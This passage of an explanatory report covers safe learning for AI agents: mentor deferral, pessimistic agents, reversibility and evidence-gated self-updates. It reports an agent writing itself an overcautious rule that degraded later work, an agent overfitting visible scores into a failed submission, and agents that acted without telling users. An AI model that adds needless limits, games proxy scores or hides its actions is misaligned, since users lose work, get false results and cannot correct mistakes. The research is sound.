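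*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example. An agent has two actions. One earns a reward of 1 each time, and the other leads to a *trap*, a state in which every later reward is 0 whatever the agent does. If the agent doesn't know which action is which, no learning rule can do well in both versions of the problem, because the agent has to act before it has any evidence. Most proofs that an agent will learn to perform well avoid this difficulty by assuming that there are no traps, or that someone resets the agent after each attempt.

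Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved what happens without that assumption. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in any computable world, its results eventually become as good as they can be from wherever it has ended up. To guarantee this, it has to keep trying everything. Therefore, in any world where near-perfect rewards can't last forever, for any given event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

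The manager should therefore ask only that the agent do at least as well as a *mentor*, not that it be certain to find the best policy eventually. A mentor is a trusted person or system that can choose an action when the agent asks. At the agency, the woman can be the mentor.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent with this aim. It starts with a collection of *world models*, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to actions, and gives each one a degree of belief. At every step, it does the following:

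1. It updates its beliefs on everything it has observed.
2. It takes the most credible world models, in order, until together they hold more than a fraction β of its belief.
3. It values each plan by the expected reward in whichever of those models is worst for that plan, and provisionally picks the plan with the highest such value.
4. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs, and works out what the mentor's way would be worth in that world.
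5. It defers to the mentor if that figure exceeds the value from step 3 by more than a random positive amount, or if the value from step 3 is zero. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

The next table gives a made-up example with rewards between 0 and 1. The remaining 2 percent of belief is spread over other models.

| World model | Belief | Mostly trattoria | Mixed bookings | Mostly grill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
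| Ratings capture what clients want | 70% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Clients tire of the trattoria | 20% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| The trattoria's shellfish is contaminated | 8% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

With β at 0.6, the agent considers only the first model and books mostly the trattoria. At 0.8 it considers the first two and mixes its bookings, and at 0.95 it considers all three and books mostly the grill. If it then draws the first world model and a mentor model worth 0.76 there, the mentor's way looks better by 0.14. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, one of Cohen and Hutter's suggestions, the agent has a 7 percent chance of asking the woman.

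The sets of models grow with β, much as info-gap theory's uncertainty sets grow with h. Since the designer fixes β and the agent maximizes the worst result, the rule is a form of maximin. But evidence changes the sets as the agent works. If inspections of the supplier lower the probability of contamination to 1 percent and leave the first two models with a combined probability of 97 percent, an agent with β set to 0.95 returns to mixed bookings without anyone changing β.

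### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns *unprecedented events*, which are events that have not happened before. If such an event is simple enough for the agent's models to represent, a β close enough to 1 makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause it. The mentor might still cause it when the agent defers to her.

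Nobody has to name the event in advance. For every such event, the collection includes a model that matches the true world model until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No evidence gathered before the event can distinguish the two. As long as the agent considers the zero-reward model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks.

The chance that this protection fails is at most

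(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true world model and c is the copy's initial belief divided by w. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period of mentor-led actions beforehand can raise w. It can't raise c, because the two models fit those actions equally well. If w is one half and c is 1 in 10,000, a calculation for this reference shows that β must be at least 0.9999995 to keep the chance of failure below 1 percent.

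The pessimism setting has the same weakness as other limits on departure. Neither the agency's accounts nor a regulator supplies its value, and the protection it gives depends on c, which reflects how the designer spread belief over the models at the start. Nobody can look up c for a harm that nobody has thought of.

The theorem's protection against unprecedented events also extends to good ones, such as a first booking at a new restaurant. Cohen and Hutter show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action the mentor would never take. Three tasting menus in a row would count as unprecedented if the woman had never booked them, but a small hidden cost in every trattoria dinner would not, because she has been incurring it all along.

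Even a highly pessimistic agent doesn't simply copy its mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one worth 1 and the other 1/2. At any level of pessimism β, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run. Pessimism restricts what the agent does for the first time, whereas a cap on the likelihood ratio restricts how much more often it does familiar things than the mentor does. An agency worried about both kinds of harm would need both limits.

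The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models and the true mentor is among its mentor models. The performance results hold only as time goes to infinity, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor. The full agent also requires far too much computation to run unless its models are very simple.

### Asking unless an action is known to be safe

Kosoy's agent learns what is safe from a mentor, whom she calls an advisor. It has a finite list of hypotheses, each covering both the world and the advisor. At regular intervals, it draws one hypothesis according to its beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If so, it takes the action. Otherwise, it delegates the choice to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does. It discards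 hypotheses once their probability falls below a threshold.

This relies on Kosoy's assumption that the advisor never enters a trap and takes a best long-run action with at least some small probability. The agent can then approach the best possible performance, not just the advisor's. If the agent plans 16 times further ahead, the bound on its average loss per step halves, while the bound on the number of delegations only doubles.

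If the advisor takes the best action one time in a hundred, the agent may come to take it every time, which is a likelihood ratio of 100. That is harmless if the advisor never enters a trap. But if the woman's bookings ruin the agency once in 10,000 nights, an agent that every night makes the kind of booking that causes this could ruin the agency within months. The assumption that the advisor is perfectly safe replaces the estimate of k, and it is harder to check.

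Kosoy's bounds apply to a finite number of situations, but a real agent rarely meets the same situation twice. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let the agent apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. The agent picks the action it would take, then finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that situation differs from the current one by more than a set threshold, the agent asks again. They proved that the agent's total shortfall relative to the mentor and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

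The bounds can grow only slightly more slowly than the number of steps. If one number describes each situation, they grow with the number of steps to the power 3/4, which is about 32,000 for a million steps, ignoring constants. With ten numbers, the power is 21/22, which gives about 530,000. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem.

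The imitator that asks for help, described earlier, also treats doubt about whether the demonstrator would take an action as a reason against it. Cohen and colleagues say that a limit based on this imitator roughly forbids anything the demonstrator *might* never do, not just what the agent knows she would never do.

### When a trial is worth its risk

Asking the woman can't show whether clients would like something she has never tried, so somebody has to run a trial to find out. Suppose the agency is considering moving from the top 40 percent of bookings to the top 20 percent. The change will either gain 10 points per booking or, if hidden harms are concentrated at the top, lose 30. Another 1,000 bookings will follow, and the manager can return to the old setting at any time. These figures and the calculations from them were made up for this report.

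To switch permanently without a trial, she should be more than 75 percent sure that the change is good. Now suppose that 20 bookings would reveal which case is true. With p as her probability that the change is good,

value of the trial = p × 10 × 1,020 − (1 − p) × 30 × 20

This is positive whenever p is above about 6 percent. A small trial limits the loss to 20 bookings but can bring a gain on all 1,020, so she can reasonably test a change she thinks will probably fail.

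At p = 50 percent, the trial is worth 4,800 points. But suppose the new setting also adds a slight chance of the billion-point disaster to each booking. Twenty dinners without a disaster are almost no evidence about such a rare event, so the agency will keep running the risk if the trial looks good. On average it will make 520 bookings at the new setting, 20 in the trial plus a 50 percent chance of 1,000 more. If the added chance is one in a billion per booking, the expected loss is 520 points and the trial is still worthwhile. At one in a million, the expected loss is 520,000 points.

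The break-even rate for the disaster is about one in 108 million, but the manager can't learn from her records or the trial whether the disaster is that rare. She needs some other reason to believe it is, such as knowing how the kitchen handles shellfish. Otherwise, she should limit trials to changes whose worst results she can repair.

### What counts as reversible

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own state, which software can always roll back, from the state of the world, which it can restore only after some actions. An agent can cancel a reservation, for example, but it can't make a client forget a bad dinner. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) separates exact restoration from compensation, difficult recovery and irreversible effects, and argues that an undo command doesn't by itself justify letting an agent act alone. Someone must also have a record of the earlier state,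 the authority to restore it and a tested way to do so. Restoring it must not destroy later work, and the action must have no irreversible effects outside the system.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) treats an action as much less consequential if the agent can reverse all its possible outcomes within a small budget, and suggests asking a human when no acceptable budget exists. This rule is useful under deep uncertainty because it doesn't require a probability for the bad outcome, but it does require a complete list of possible outcomes.

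Undoing a mistake also depends on someone noticing it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents that saw incomplete records before acting. In one version of the test, four of them acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action could be undone. In another version, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Acting more freely is reasonable when mistakes are easy to undo, but users won't undo mistakes they don't know about.

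### A lesson that made an agent too cautious

An agent that revises its own behavior can also overreact. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents sequences of machine-learning tasks, usually allowing 30 minutes per task. One version of each agent kept its session and files between tasks, and the other started afresh each time.

In one series, the agent Opus 5 began its first task by launching a large set of experiments before it had saved a usable answer. It ran out of time and submitted nothing. It correctly diagnosed the mistake and wrote itself a rule to produce a valid answer within about three minutes, before any tuning, and to keep later experiments small.

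The rule prevented another empty submission but led to worse answers on both later tasks. On one of them, the agent with the rule trained a modest model on part of the data and made two valid attempts, while the version without it combined 11 neural networks and made eight. The agent with the rule ranked a positive case above a negative one 97.8% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the other version, so it got about 11 times as many pairs wrong. Over the whole series, it made 4 valid attempts, compared with 28 for the version that started afresh.

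The researchers chose this single case as an illustration, and competition for the computer's resources may explain some of the difference. Still, the agent's log shows it applying the rule. It mistakenly treated a safeguard as a limit on exploration. Qin and colleagues suggest saving a safe answer first, then spending the remaining time on bolder ones. They also suggest recording the conditions in which a lesson arose and what would justify changing it. If the agency drops every seafood restaurant after one case of food poisoning, it should likewise write down which inspection result would justify adding them back.

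In the same experiments, another agent, Kimi K3, made the opposite error. It found a formula that scored 0.961 on the data it could see and 0.593 on hidden data, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. It kept refining the formula until the visible score reached 0.9998, and submitted a version that scored −1.354 on the hidden data.

### Evidence before an update becomes permanent

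Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a procedure to prevent errors like Kimi's. An agent may suggest any change to its own prompts, memory or tools, but the change becomes permanent only after these steps:

1. Freeze the proposed version, so that it can't change during testing.
2. Test it on fresh tasks that played no part in designing it.
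3. On a separate sample, compare the everyday evaluator with a more trusted one, and subtract a cautious estimate of how much the everyday evaluator flatters the new version.
4. Require a lower bound on the improvement to exceed a margin set in advance.
5. Require every protected ability to stay within a set tolerance of a fixed reference version.
6. Check fixed rules, such as which tools the agent may use.
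7. Run the new version on limited work, and restore the old one if it fails.

The fixed reference in step 5 prevents slow decline. If each version could be 2 points worse than the one before, performance could fall 20 points over ten updates, but if each version is compared with a fixed reference, the total loss can't exceed 2. The procedure also requires stronger evidence for each successive proposal, which keeps the overall chance of approving a bad one below a chosen level, however many the agent makes. High-confidence policy improvement, by contrast, lost its guarantee after enough rounds.

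Lonkar tested the statistical part in a simulation of 3,000 campaigns, each with ten proposed updates. Each update had an even chance of being harmful, and harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10. In one condition, the evaluator overrated every update by 0.25, so harmful updates appeared to raise the score by 0.15, which exceeded the required margin of 0.05. Without step 3, at least one harmful update passed in 2,997 campaigns. This was nearly every campaign that contained one, since about three in 3,000 would contain none by chance. With step 3, no harmful update passed in any campaign.

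With this protection, the test needed more observations to accept good updates. It accepted between 53 and 76 percent of them with 5,000 observations in each sample, depending on the evaluator's bias, and all of them with 20,000. The protection failed when the comparison in step 3 used unrepresentative tasks. When that sample showed an evaluator bias of 0.05 instead of the true 0.25, the test accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 campaigns.

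The simulation used invented scores and no real agent, so it is better evidence for the arithmetic than for the procedure's practical value. The data requirement is also a serious obstacle. To be fairly sure of accepting an update that beats the margin by 0.10, Lonkar's cautious formula requires about 85,000 observations per test for the first proposal and 232,000 for the hundredth. An agency with 1,000 bookings would usually get an inconclusive result and keep its current limit. Keeping the limit is the right default when a mistake could be permanent, but for reversible changes a short trial would be much less demanding.

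### Signs that a limit is too tight or too loose

The manager can't tell from average results alone which error she is making. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example with four patients who each receive either surgery or medication, twice. Surgery both times has the best total result, 30, but half of those operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only the first time gives a total of 29 and lowers that share to a quarter.

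The table draws on this example and the evidence above.

| Sign | Likely error | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The mentor almost always gives the answer the agent had planned | Too tight | Let the agent act alone in those situations |
| Results miss the requirement while violations stay far below the tolerance | Too tight | Widen the limit in a small, reversible trial |
| One failure led to a rule, and nobody recorded when to revisit it | Too tight | Keep the safeguard and test bolder options behind it |
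| Proxy scores rise while separately measured results stay flat or fall | Too loose | Fall back to the last setting where both rose |
| Each version matches the one before, but the latest is worse than the original | Too loose | Restore the original and compare future versions with it |
| The average holds up while more clients do worse than under the old bookings | Too loose | Hold the limit and find out which clients lose |
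| The agent rarely asks in unfamiliar situations, or people learn of its mistakes late | Too loose | Require it to ask first and report what it did |

Signs of both errors can appear together. An agent may question the woman about every routine dinner and then, without asking, book an untested restaurant for a client with an allergy. Raising or lowering q would make one of these problems worse. The manager should instead change the rule for when the agent asks, so that its questions concern the bookings it knows least about and the harms it could not undo.
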